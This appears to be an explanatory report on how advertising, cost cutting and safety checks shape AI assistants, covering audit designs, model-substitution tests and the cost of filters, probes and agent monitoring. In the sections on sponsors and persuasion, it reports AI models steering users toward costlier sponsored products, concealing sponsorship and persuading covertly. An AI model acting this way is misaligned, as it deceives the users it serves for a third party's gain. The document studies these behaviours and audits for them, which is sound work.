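Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI as the tests began, expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but worried about later ones. In her essay, she argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on those disclosures could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She cited Facebook as a precedent, saying it had promised users control of their data and a vote on its policies, then let those promises erode as its advertising business grew.

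OpenAI replies that ads fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe, and that keeping the free and cheap plans fast and reliable takes a lot of infrastructure. This is a good argument for having ads of some kind, but it doesn't address Hitzig's prediction that the rules will weaken. She also rejected the idea that the only options are advertising and excluding people. She suggested that business customers could subsidise everyone else, or that an independent body could have binding power over how the company uses conversations. Anthropic has said it may consider cheaper plans and regional prices, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* (2026).

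Poorer users may also be more likely to see ads. Emma Lurie and colleagues set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads from about 128,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that each extra $1,000 of household income lowered the odds of seeing an ad by about 2 per cent. If that holds across the range, an account representing an area $50,000 richer would have 64 per cent lower odds. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern and didn't conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. But if ads do worsen answers, the people whom the access argument is meant to help would get the worst advice.

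### Whether models favour a sponsor

Models will often favour a sponsor if encouraged to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights on behalf of a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. The models chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, with 100 trials for each combination of model, amount of reasoning and type of customer.

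Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. The models recommended it 64 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to those who seemed poor. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models that favoured the sponsor least, but in a separate test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time.

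These models are about a year old, and the researchers supplied the instruction themselves. The experiment shows that a company could skew its assistant's answers with a one- or two-sentence instruction, without retraining the model. It is not evidence that OpenAI or anyone else has done so in a general assistant.

Users may be able to defend themselves simply by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models and found that such a request, about thirty tokens long, sharply reduced the sponsored recommendations. This probably works because a table puts the two prices side by side, but it only helps people who think to ask for one.

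### Whether people notice, and whether labels help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. Some people used a search engine and others talked to one of five leading models. A random fifth of the catalogue was secretly "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

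| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

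The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a zero. Most people scored zero. When the model was set up to persuade, only 22 per cent noticed any bias, although those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting.

Persuasion had a large effect on whether people chose a sponsored book, while position had little. This is fairly reassuring about ads shown in their own box, but worrying about sponsors influencing the answer itself. Labeling lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, too small a change to rule out chance. With samples of this size, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1, so the result doesn't prove that labels don't work, though people often report it that way. Even with a 12-point fall, persuasion would still lead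 far more people to choose a sponsored book than placement would.

The stakes were also low, since most participants preferred a $1 bonus to keeping their book. People may be more careful when choosing a mattress or a loan. However, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), an earlier study of 179 people, also found that participants struggled to spot ads woven into a chatbot's answers.

In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. If most people can't tell when advertising has biased an answer, we would expect trust to stay steady whether or not the answers had changed.

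### An audit with paired accounts

An outside auditor can test ChatGPT by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. It is better to use only free accounts, because paying customers may get a different model, and to choose at random which accounts opt out of ads. The accounts should be in the same country, with the same settings and no earlier conversations. Halfway through, the auditor can swap the two groups so that any peculiarity of an account affects the results with and without ads equally.

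The auditor should ask questions that attract ads. Lurie's accounts received about one ad for every 35 conversations, while Evertune, a marketing company, found ads on 72 per cent of answers to shopper-like prompts with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300". The auditor should also ask about health, where OpenAI doesn't allow ads. If the two groups get different answers to the health questions too, the cause is probably something other than an ad in that conversation.

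The auditor needs to ask both groups the same question several times, at about the same time and always in a new conversation. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 answers to product questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. Comparing one answer from each account would therefore show many differences that have nothing to do with advertising. The auditor also has to use the app. The API is cheaper and easier to automate, but on average only 12 per cent of the websites cited by ChatGPT's app and API were the same.

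The auditor should list the companies that advertise on ChatGPT before the test starts, then count how often each group's answers recommend one of them first. Checking whether an answer recommends the company in the ad below it would be misleading, because a question about meal kits will bring up meal-kit companies in both the answer and the ad, even if the systems that produce them never interact.

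The auditor then removes the ads and anything else that reveals the account, shuffles each pair of answers, and has at least two people judge their quality without knowing which account each came from. *LLMAdBench* (2026) has suitable questions, such as which version is more useful apart from the ad, and which seems more trustworthy and less manipulative. Raters can miss an omission, so someone should also record the price of the first recommendation and whether the answer mentions a cheaper alternative.

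The sample depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to find. Suppose 20 per cent of answers recommend an advertiser first when there are no ads. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs roughly this many answers:

| Share with ads | Answers in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 290 |
| 25% | 1,090 |
| 22% | 6,500 |

These numbers assume that answers are independent, but answers from the same account may resemble each other. With 50 answers per account and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the sample has to double (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). Detecting a five-point rise would then take about 2,200 answers from 44 accounts in each group, or 88 accounts in all, about as many as Lurie and colleagues used. If the audit found no difference, it would rule out an effect larger than about 3.5 points.

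If answers change only when an ad appears, the choice of questions matters even more. Suppose an ad raises the share by five points and ads appear on 72 per cent of answers. The average rise is then 3.6 points, and the auditor needs about twice as many answers as for a five-point rise. Search Engine Land reported a study that found ads on only 26 per cent of commercial prompts. At that rate the average rise is 1.3 points, and the auditor needs about 15 times as many. The auditor can't just discard the answers without ads, because an answer's wording may affect whether an ad appears.

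The same study found that ChatGPT's answers cited only 3.63 per cent of the advertisers. That makes crude favouritism unlikely, but the figure needs to be compared with the rate for similar companies that don't advertise. If that rate were 2 per cent, advertisers would be cited almost twice as often.

### What paired accounts can't detect

The audit compares accounts at one moment, so it can't detect a change that affects all of them. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to favour profitable subjects, or picked a new version because it earned more from ads, people who had opted out would get the same skewed answers as everyone else. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check for such subtle changes without access to the training. Outsiders can't prove a change without that access, but they could find strong evidence of one by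 keeping records of ChatGPT's answers for long enough.

Comparing answers before and after advertising is not enough by itself to show that advertising changed them. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, analysed 206,412 ChatGPT answers covering 43 brands and concluded that OpenAI had changed its algorithm 46 days before announcing ads, to prepare for them. The number of sources per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 during those weeks, and improvements to search could have had the same effect. Of the 43 brands, 24 (56 per cent) lost visibility, which is close to what one would expect if the change had reordered the brands at random.

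More than 100,000 advertisers joined at different times, which allows a better method. Every week, the auditor asks ChatGPT the same set of questions and records how often it recommends each brand. The auditor then compares the change after a brand starts advertising with the change for similar brands that never advertise. Companies often advertise when they launch something good, which would lead ChatGPT to recommend them more anyway, so the auditor also asks Claude the same questions. Both assistants should recommend a better product more often. If only ChatGPT kept recommending new advertisers more often, that would be hard to explain without some influence from advertising, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

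Tests that use new accounts would also miss any steering that depends on personal history, because ChatGPT has far more information about someone who has used it for three years than about an account set up last week. Volunteers could share their own conversations, but then the auditor couldn't control what they ask.

The audit would need a different design for Meta AI, because Meta uses its conversations to sell ads outside the assistant. An auditor could compare how often the assistant asks users about their plans and purchases in countries where Meta uses chats for advertising and in the UK, the EU and South Korea, where it doesn't. Local law and custom could explain a difference between the two groups at any one time, so a change in one group soon after Meta changed its policy there would be more useful evidence.

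## Testing whether users are given a cheaper model

A company can widen its margin by earning more from each answer, for example through advertising, or by spending less on it. When an assistant seems to get worse, some users suspect that the company has switched to a cheaper model. Outsiders can often show that the answers got worse, but it is much harder to show that the company changed the model, let alone that it did so to save money.

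### Six ways to spend less

The savings below use the illustrative costs from earlier sections, about a tenth of a cent for a short answer and one cent for an answer with 5,000 reasoning tokens.

| Method | Example of the saving | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing each request to a cheaper or more expensive model | Sending half the reasoning questions to a quick model cuts the average from 1 cent to 0.55 | Similar questions get very different answers |
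| Training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) | 8 billion parameters need about a ninth of the arithmetic of 70 billion | Common questions go well, unusual ones badly |
| Quantisation | Halving the bytes per number halves the memory a chip has to read for the model | Often nothing |
| Less reasoning | Halving the 5,000 reasoning tokens saves 45 per cent | Faster replies, more mistakes on hard problems |
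| Shorter memory of the conversation | Keeping 20,000 of 100,000 tokens cuts the reading of stored results by 80 per cent | The assistant forgets earlier instructions |
| Tighter usage limits | Each answer costs the same, but there are fewer of them | A refusal to continue, or a switch to a smaller model |

Unlike bigger batches or speculative decoding, these methods can make an answer worse, depending on the question. A quick model can write a birthday greeting as well as a slower one, but it might give a worse answer to a tax question.

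A company can announce a change that most users never notice, because most people don't read release notes. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from March 2026 paying customers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead, a smaller model that didn't appear in the model menu. In October OpenAI warned in the notes that some subscribers' default for work tasks might change from GPT-6.1 Sol with light reasoning to GPT-6.1 Terra with medium reasoning.

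Cuts to usage limits are harder to hide than a switch to a cheaper model. In September 2026 OpenAI emailed subscribers on its $200 plan to announce a smaller allowance for coding and other agent work. A month later it cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance on its $100 and $500 plans. It seems more likely that OpenAI had spare chips than too few, though pressure from subscribers could also explain the change.

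### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made the default in ChatGPT a router that sent each question either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that Sam Altman had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess". Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them.

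Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two complaints that are easy to confuse. Some people thought the router was sending all their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Others missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed without warning. A Reddit post calling the launch a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes, but the passage Platformer quotes is about losing GPT-4o's warmth and doesn't mention cost.

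OpenAI backed down within days, bringing GPT-4o back for paying users and promising to show which model was answering. It also said it had fixed faulty routing. Paying users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and could send 3,000 reasoning messages a week before a smaller model took over.

The router increased the use of expensive models. Altman said soon after the launch that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. If those were shares of answers, then at the illustrative costs the average free answer became about 50 per cent more expensive and the average Plus answer twice as expensive, so the router would not have saved money on reasoning. Some subscribers who had always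 picked a reasoning model may have got a cheaper one than before.

On 11 December OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI announced the change that day at the end of a long release-notes entry about GPT-5.2, though The Decoder calls the removal quiet. If free users went back to choosing reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, the average cost of their answers would have fallen by about a third.

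OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice, and told WIRED that these users preferred the ordinary chat. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning can take minutes. The Decoder correctly adds that reasoning costs money, but cites nobody who said that cost drove the decision. The evidence is therefore better for a usage motive than for a cost motive. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had also done well on usage.

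Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider to set how much it reasons (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text chats and a "Think" button. By October paying users had moved to GPT-6 Sol and free users to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI now discloses this division, so a free user who gets a cheaper model is getting what the company said it would provide.

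OpenAI has also changed how long its models reason. In September 2025 it let subscribers choose a thinking time and shortened the default. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the "Standard" and "Light" settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and by mistake also shortened "Extended", the setting for longer reasoning. It cut "Standard" slightly again on 3 February and repaired "Extended" the next day. The release notes list the 2026 changes under 4 February, so subscribers who had complained for 25 days that "Extended" had got worse were right. OpenAI said that users preferred faster replies, but less reasoning also costs less, so it could have made the changes for either reason.

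### Complaints about Claude in 2025

In August 2025 users complained that Claude had got worse, and many suspected Anthropic of saving on chips. Anthropic published a post-mortem on 17 September that blamed three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises them:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
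- A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the text from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, starting on 25 August.
- A compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, contained a bug that upset the choice of the next token. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error had begun by 5 August and got worse from 29 August, according to the status notice that Willison (2025) quotes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it had failed to notice the problems for too long. But Anthropic denied the main accusation, saying it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

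Anthropic had a possible motive, since its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged capacity problems in July and August. Still, the details support its account. If it had been saving chips at busy times, answers would have worsened at the same hours every weekday and recovered at night. The bugs instead affected particular models, chips and dates, and some produced corrupted text, which is an unlikely result of trying to save money. Users with dated logs could have checked for the weekday pattern by comparing busy and quiet hours.

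Cost may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which gives it more capacity but requires separate engineering for each. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether that flexibility was worth the damage to customers' experience. If Anthropic could get all the chips it needed from one supplier, it would have fewer systems in which such bugs could go unnoticed.

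### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next round of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the explanation was less favourable to the company. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three overlapping changes that affected different users.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Waits on the high setting had sometimes been long enough to make the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits. A notice in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the cut the wrong trade-off.

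On 26 March, Anthropic tried to save memory by changing how Claude resumed conversations after an hour without activity. By then, its servers no longer hold the stored results of a conversation and have to process all of it again, so the company decided to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

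Then on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who suspected that "latency" was a convenient excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. The user may be partly right about the plan to delete old reasoning, since Anthropic itself describes it as an efficiency improvement. Boris Cherny gave the example of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation and uses up much of their allowance with one message. On a flat-fee plan, a saving for the company also makes the user's allowance last longer, so it is hard to separate the motive of saving money from that of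 helping users. The bug saved nothing, because it kept changing the conversation and made the stored results useless. Anthropic thinks this is why users' allowances ran out so fast.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is accurate if "model" means the weights, which stayed the same. But the company knowingly chose a default setting that gave slightly worse answers, and Claude Code users judge the product by its answers. Anthropic was also short of chips that spring, and told Fortune that computing was "a constraint across the entire industry". A shortage would be reason enough to reduce reasoning even if every answer made money.

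Some users had complaints that the post-mortem did not cover. They said that Claude Code handed parts of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. In a chat, the user can see a bad answer and correct it, but an automated process may carry the mistake through several more steps before anyone notices.

One user's records supported the complaints. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had started doing less research before editing files. Her tasks may also have changed over those weeks, so the cause can't be established from the logs alone. But her findings match what one would expect from less reasoning and lost memory.

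### Detecting a substituted model

Businesses that buy a named model through an API have a stronger claim to receive it than people using an app, because they pay for that specific model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a customer can detect a seller who secretly substitutes another model. It focuses on quantised copies, which are cheaper to run and hard to tell from the original.

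| Test | What it caught | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | In earlier work, about 98 per cent accuracy between different models and 80 per cent between sizes of one model | About 50 per cent for quantised copies, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | The model's family and developer | Size and precision; a hidden instruction can also make it lie |
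| Compare the statistics of many answers | Some quantised copies of large models | Small models, and sellers who substitute only some answers |
| Run standard tests of ability | Large drops in quality | Most quantised copies |
| Compare the probabilities the model gave each token | Even small changes to a model | Most APIs give few or none of these probabilities |

The third test asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. It shuffles the two sets together many times and checks whether the real difference between them is larger than the differences produced by shuffling. When a seller used a substitute model for a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. It also gave false alarms, because two honest companies can run the same model with different software and get noticeably different text. Even with randomness turned off, the researchers ran 100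 questions through their own copies of two models and never got an answer that exactly matched the one from a commercial service.

A seller who expects an audit can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. An auditor should therefore write new questions that look like ordinary use.

The strongest remedy needs the seller's help. Some Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and produce a signed record of the software and model inside it. In a test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, using the sealed area reduced total output by less than 3 per cent, although the first token took 16 per cent longer. The slowdown is therefore a weak reason for sellers to refuse, but customers would have to trust the chipmaker, and few sellers have an incentive to be the first to offer it.

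Newer audits address some of these gaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, which resell access to other companies' models. It builds statistical fingerprints of 16 models from 10 families, then tries to determine whether a relay has replaced a model completely and to estimate what share of requests it has diverted. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tests whether a service delivers the amount of reasoning it sells, without using a trusted copy for comparison. The general idea behind such tests is that if "high" and "medium" effort are really the same product, swapping the labels on pairs of answers should make no systematic difference.

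Most of these methods are harder to use on ChatGPT or Claude than on open models. An outsider can download Llama and learn how the real model behaves, but only OpenAI has a copy of GPT-6. The best substitute is a dated record of the same service's earlier answers, which can show that something changed but not whether it was the model, its instructions or its reasoning time.

### Quality and safety after compression

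Quantisation to 8 bits often does little damage. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test before quantisation and 77.8 per cent after, and 35.6 per cent on hard mathematics both times. The smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent on the mathematics. The size of that fall is uncertain, because the quantised 8B model got exactly the same score in all four runs, which is suspicious for a test meant to include randomness.

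These tests measure knowledge and reasoning. They don't show whether a compressed model still refuses dangerous requests or admits that it is unsure. Another model's everyday answers may contain few refusals, so a model trained to imitate them may not learn to refuse reliably unless its developer includes refusals on purpose. Small changes in score also matter more for refusals. If a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests and a cheaper copy refuses 94, the score has dropped by four points but the number of harmful answers has tripled. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need to test each model on about 370 dangerous requests. The auditor would also need a set of harmless requests to check that the cheaper copy hasn't started refusing more or less of everything.

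OpenAI's own comparisons found that using a quick model instead of a reasoning model did not reduce safety in conversations with signs of acute distress. The GPT-5 router originally sent these conversations to reasoning models, but in October 2025 OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled them just as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and began sending them to Instant. When OpenAI removed the router in December, free users lost this protection. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. That is a reasonable defence if the tests resemble real conversations, but outsiders can't check that from the announcement.

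Cheap and expensive models differ modestly in factual accuracy. In OpenAI's test on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model free users got, gave 62 per cent fewer answers with at least one factual error than the older GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model subscribers got, gave 68 per cent fewer. For every 100 faulty answers from the old model, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32, so Luna gave about a fifth more than Sol. These results do not isolate the effect of quantisation or imitation training, because the models differ in other ways too.

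### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose an auditor tested Wren's assistant in January, when it answered 80 per cent of questions correctly, and wants to know whether it has since dropped to 75 per cent. With the same chance of detection and level of significance as in the advertising audit, the number of answers needed each time is about

n = 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

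The auditor could ask 218 questions five times each, each time in a new conversation. Each round would cost about $150 at 14 cents an answer, which is roughly the list price of a reasoning answer from Claude Opus 4.8.

Asking the same questions in both rounds and comparing each question's two answers can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, because easy questions and impossible ones add little noise. If 10 per cent of the answers change from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, this method needs only about 470 questions, asked once in each round. Smaller drops require many more. Without pairing the answers, detecting a fall from 80 to 77 per cent takes about 2,900 answers in each round, and detecting the difference that quantisation made to Llama 3 70B's knowledge score would take about 250,000.

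Faults that affect only some requests are just as hard to find. If the 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted at the worst hour had been answered correctly 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, average accuracy would have dropped by 3.2 points. An auditor would have needed about 2,600 answers from that hour to detect the drop. Some users got much worse answers during those weeks, but a routine test could easily have missed the problem.

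A significant drop in the score still doesn't prove that the company changed the model. In April 2026 two sentences in Claude Code's instructions lowered a test score while the model stayed the same. A broken tool can also lower the score. If 5 of every 100 questions depend on a web search that has stopped working, the score falls from 80 to 75 per cent. Users are worse off in both cases, but not because they were given a cheaper model.

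To rule this out, the auditor should run the same questions through the API, with fixed instructions, a fixed reasoning setting and no tools. If the app gets worse and the API doesn't, the company has probably changed the instructions, the tools or the reasoning time, or is using a different model in the app. If both get worse, the more likely cause is the model or the way the company runs it. The auditor also needs to save the old answers and mark them again alongside the new ones, in case the marking has become stricter.

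Frequent testing produces false alarms. An auditor who runs a test every week at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one in 20 weeks, even if nothing changes. Repeating the test with new questions before publishing an alarming result removes most false alarms, but the delay gives the company time to fix a bug. The auditor should therefore repeat the test within a day or two and keep the first set of answers.

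## Estimating what safety checks add to the cost of an answer

A company can also save money by checking its answers less. How much it can save depends on how much extra computing the checks add to each answer, which is called the safety overhead. Published figures for this overhead range from about 1 per cent to 24 per cent, partly because they measure different things.

### Running costs and one-off costs

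Four kinds of check cost money while people use an assistant:

- Filters read requests and replies and block harmful ones. Companies usually call them classifiers, because they sort text into categories.
- Monitors follow a whole conversation, or everything an agent does during a task.
- The model may reason about the company's rules before it answers, which adds reasoning tokens.
- People review the cases that software can't settle.

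Testing before release costs the same whether the assistant then answers a million questions or a trillion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic paid $95,000 to outsiders who tried to break its filters. Spread over ten billion answers, that is about a thousandth of a cent each. Checks on models still in development don't belong in the cost of an answer either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for customers, and only the last group adds to the cost of serving them.

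### Working out the overhead

The running costs fit a short formula:

added cost per answer = cost of checking all traffic + (share escalated × cost of a closer review) + (share wrongly refused × margin lost per refusal)

Suppose Wren sells a business a reasoning answer for 2 cents that costs 1 cent to produce. To review an answer closely, a second model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about it, which cost 0.185 cents at $1.85 per million. Wren can review every answer this way, or use a very cheap first check to select 5.5 per cent of them for close review.

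| Cents per answer | Review everything | Review 5.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Check on all traffic | 0.185 | 0.0001 |
| Closer review | – | 0.0102 |
| Wrongful refusals (0.05 per cent, losing 1 cent each) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.186 | 0.011 |
| Gross margin, 50 per cent without checks | 41% | 49.5% |

The percentage overhead is higher for shorter answers. A 500-token answer costs only 0.09 cents, so the same selective review would add about 11 per cent instead of 1. Human review can cost more than automated checking. Sending one answer in 10,000 to a person who earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes already adds 0.01 cents per answer, as much as all of Wren's automated checking.

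Serving costs take up more of a company's revenue when its margins are thin, so safety checks hurt it far more than they hurt a company with healthy margins. The next table shows the gross margin after adding the checks.

| Checks add to serving cost | Margin was 20% | Margin was 50% | Margin was 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 49.5% | 84.9% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 47.5% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 40.0% | 82.0% |
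| 24% | 0.8% | 38.0% | 81.4% |

A company's reported margin probably includes its checks already, so subtracting them again would count them twice.

### From 24 per cent to 1

The 2025 filters guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and estimated that the filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference. They calculated this figure by applying estimated token costs to a random sample of real traffic and assuming efficient software.

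Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead of the 2026 version at roughly 1 per cent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This figure is also a calculation, and it is for a more expensive model, so the filter's cost is a smaller percentage of the total. Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.0 was five times its price for Sonnet 4.5. If the running costs differed by the same factor, the same filter would add about 5 per cent to the cost of a Sonnet answer.

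*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing one set of filters with another. It sets the cost of the older design at 100.

| Design | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one for about 10 per cent | 27.8 | 0.036% |
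| Probe first, larger filter for about 5.5 per cent | 3.5 | 0.050% |

So the filters themselves became about 29 times cheaper. If the older design added 23.7 per cent to the cost of an answer, the newest would add 0.8 per cent, even on a Sonnet model. That is lower than the 5 per cent estimated from list prices, but both figures are far below 23.7 per cent.

The savings came in three steps. A newer and better-optimised version of the large filter cost a third as much, which cut the figure from 150 to about 50. The researchers then put a small filter in front of it that cost a third as much as the large one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Together the two filters should have cost about 22, not far below the published 27.8.

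The last step replaced the small filter with a probe. As a model writes each token, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. In the paper's example, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe adds so little computation that nearly all the remaining cost comes from the 5.5 per cent of exchanges that go to the large filter.

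A first check can raise many false alarms because it only sends exchanges for a closer look. Out of 10,000 exchanges, the probe sends about 550 to a better filter, and the system refuses 5. But a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the better filter, as *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running models, also points out.

Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the cheaper design, against 13 in 695,000 on the older one. The cheaper design shows no sign of protecting less well, but with so few cases, its lower rate could be due to chance.

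### Probes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind independently reached similar results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one answering could double the cost of serving the exchange. Their best probes made about as few errors as a language model used as a filter, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

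Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked slightly better than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and only the uncertain ones went to Flash, so the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Probes that are cheap to run can still be expensive to develop. Simple probes trained on short prompts worked badly on very long prompts, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. A different kind of probe, which needed only short training examples, largely solved this problem. Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini.

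### OpenAI's larger figures

OpenAI's published figures are much higher. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that in some OpenAI launches, a model that reasons about safety policy took up to 16 per cent of total computing, which adds up to 19 per cent to the computing used for everything else. This is a peak figure, because OpenAI often starts a launch with strict rules and heavy checking and adjusts them later.

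In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the cost of monitoring at "roughly 20%" of the inference computing it monitors. This is poor evidence of what safety checks add to the cost of each answer, because the figure was for training, testing and other work inside OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* called it a "severe efficiency tax" that would squeeze margins. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said customers wouldn't pay for the monitoring, and that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors.

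It became more relevant in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", through a system that parallels the internal one. OpenAI doesn't say what percentage this adds. If the customer system also added 20 per cent, and agents made up 79 per cent of tokens, as they do on OpenRouter, the average overhead would be about 16 per cent.

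### Whether checks become cheap

Anthropic's results strongly support the argument that checks become cheap once a company has a reason to work on them. Cunningham and colleagues write that the cost and refusals of the 2025 filters limited their use. Within a year, the researchers had removed most of that cost. Even at 24 per cent, the overhead was smaller than many ordinary differences in serving cost. Wren could cover it by raising utilisation from 30 to 37 per cent.

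OpenAI's monitoring is the best evidence against generalising from this. It also starts with a cheap check of the model's activations at every token, yet it adds 20 per cent to the cost of the work it monitors. Most of that expense must come from the later stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human review. If OpenAI escalated 5.5 per cent of the work, as Anthropic does, each closer review would have to cost 3.6 times as much as the work it examined. Deciding whether an agent has exceeded its authority is a broader job than looking for forbidden chemistry in a conversation.

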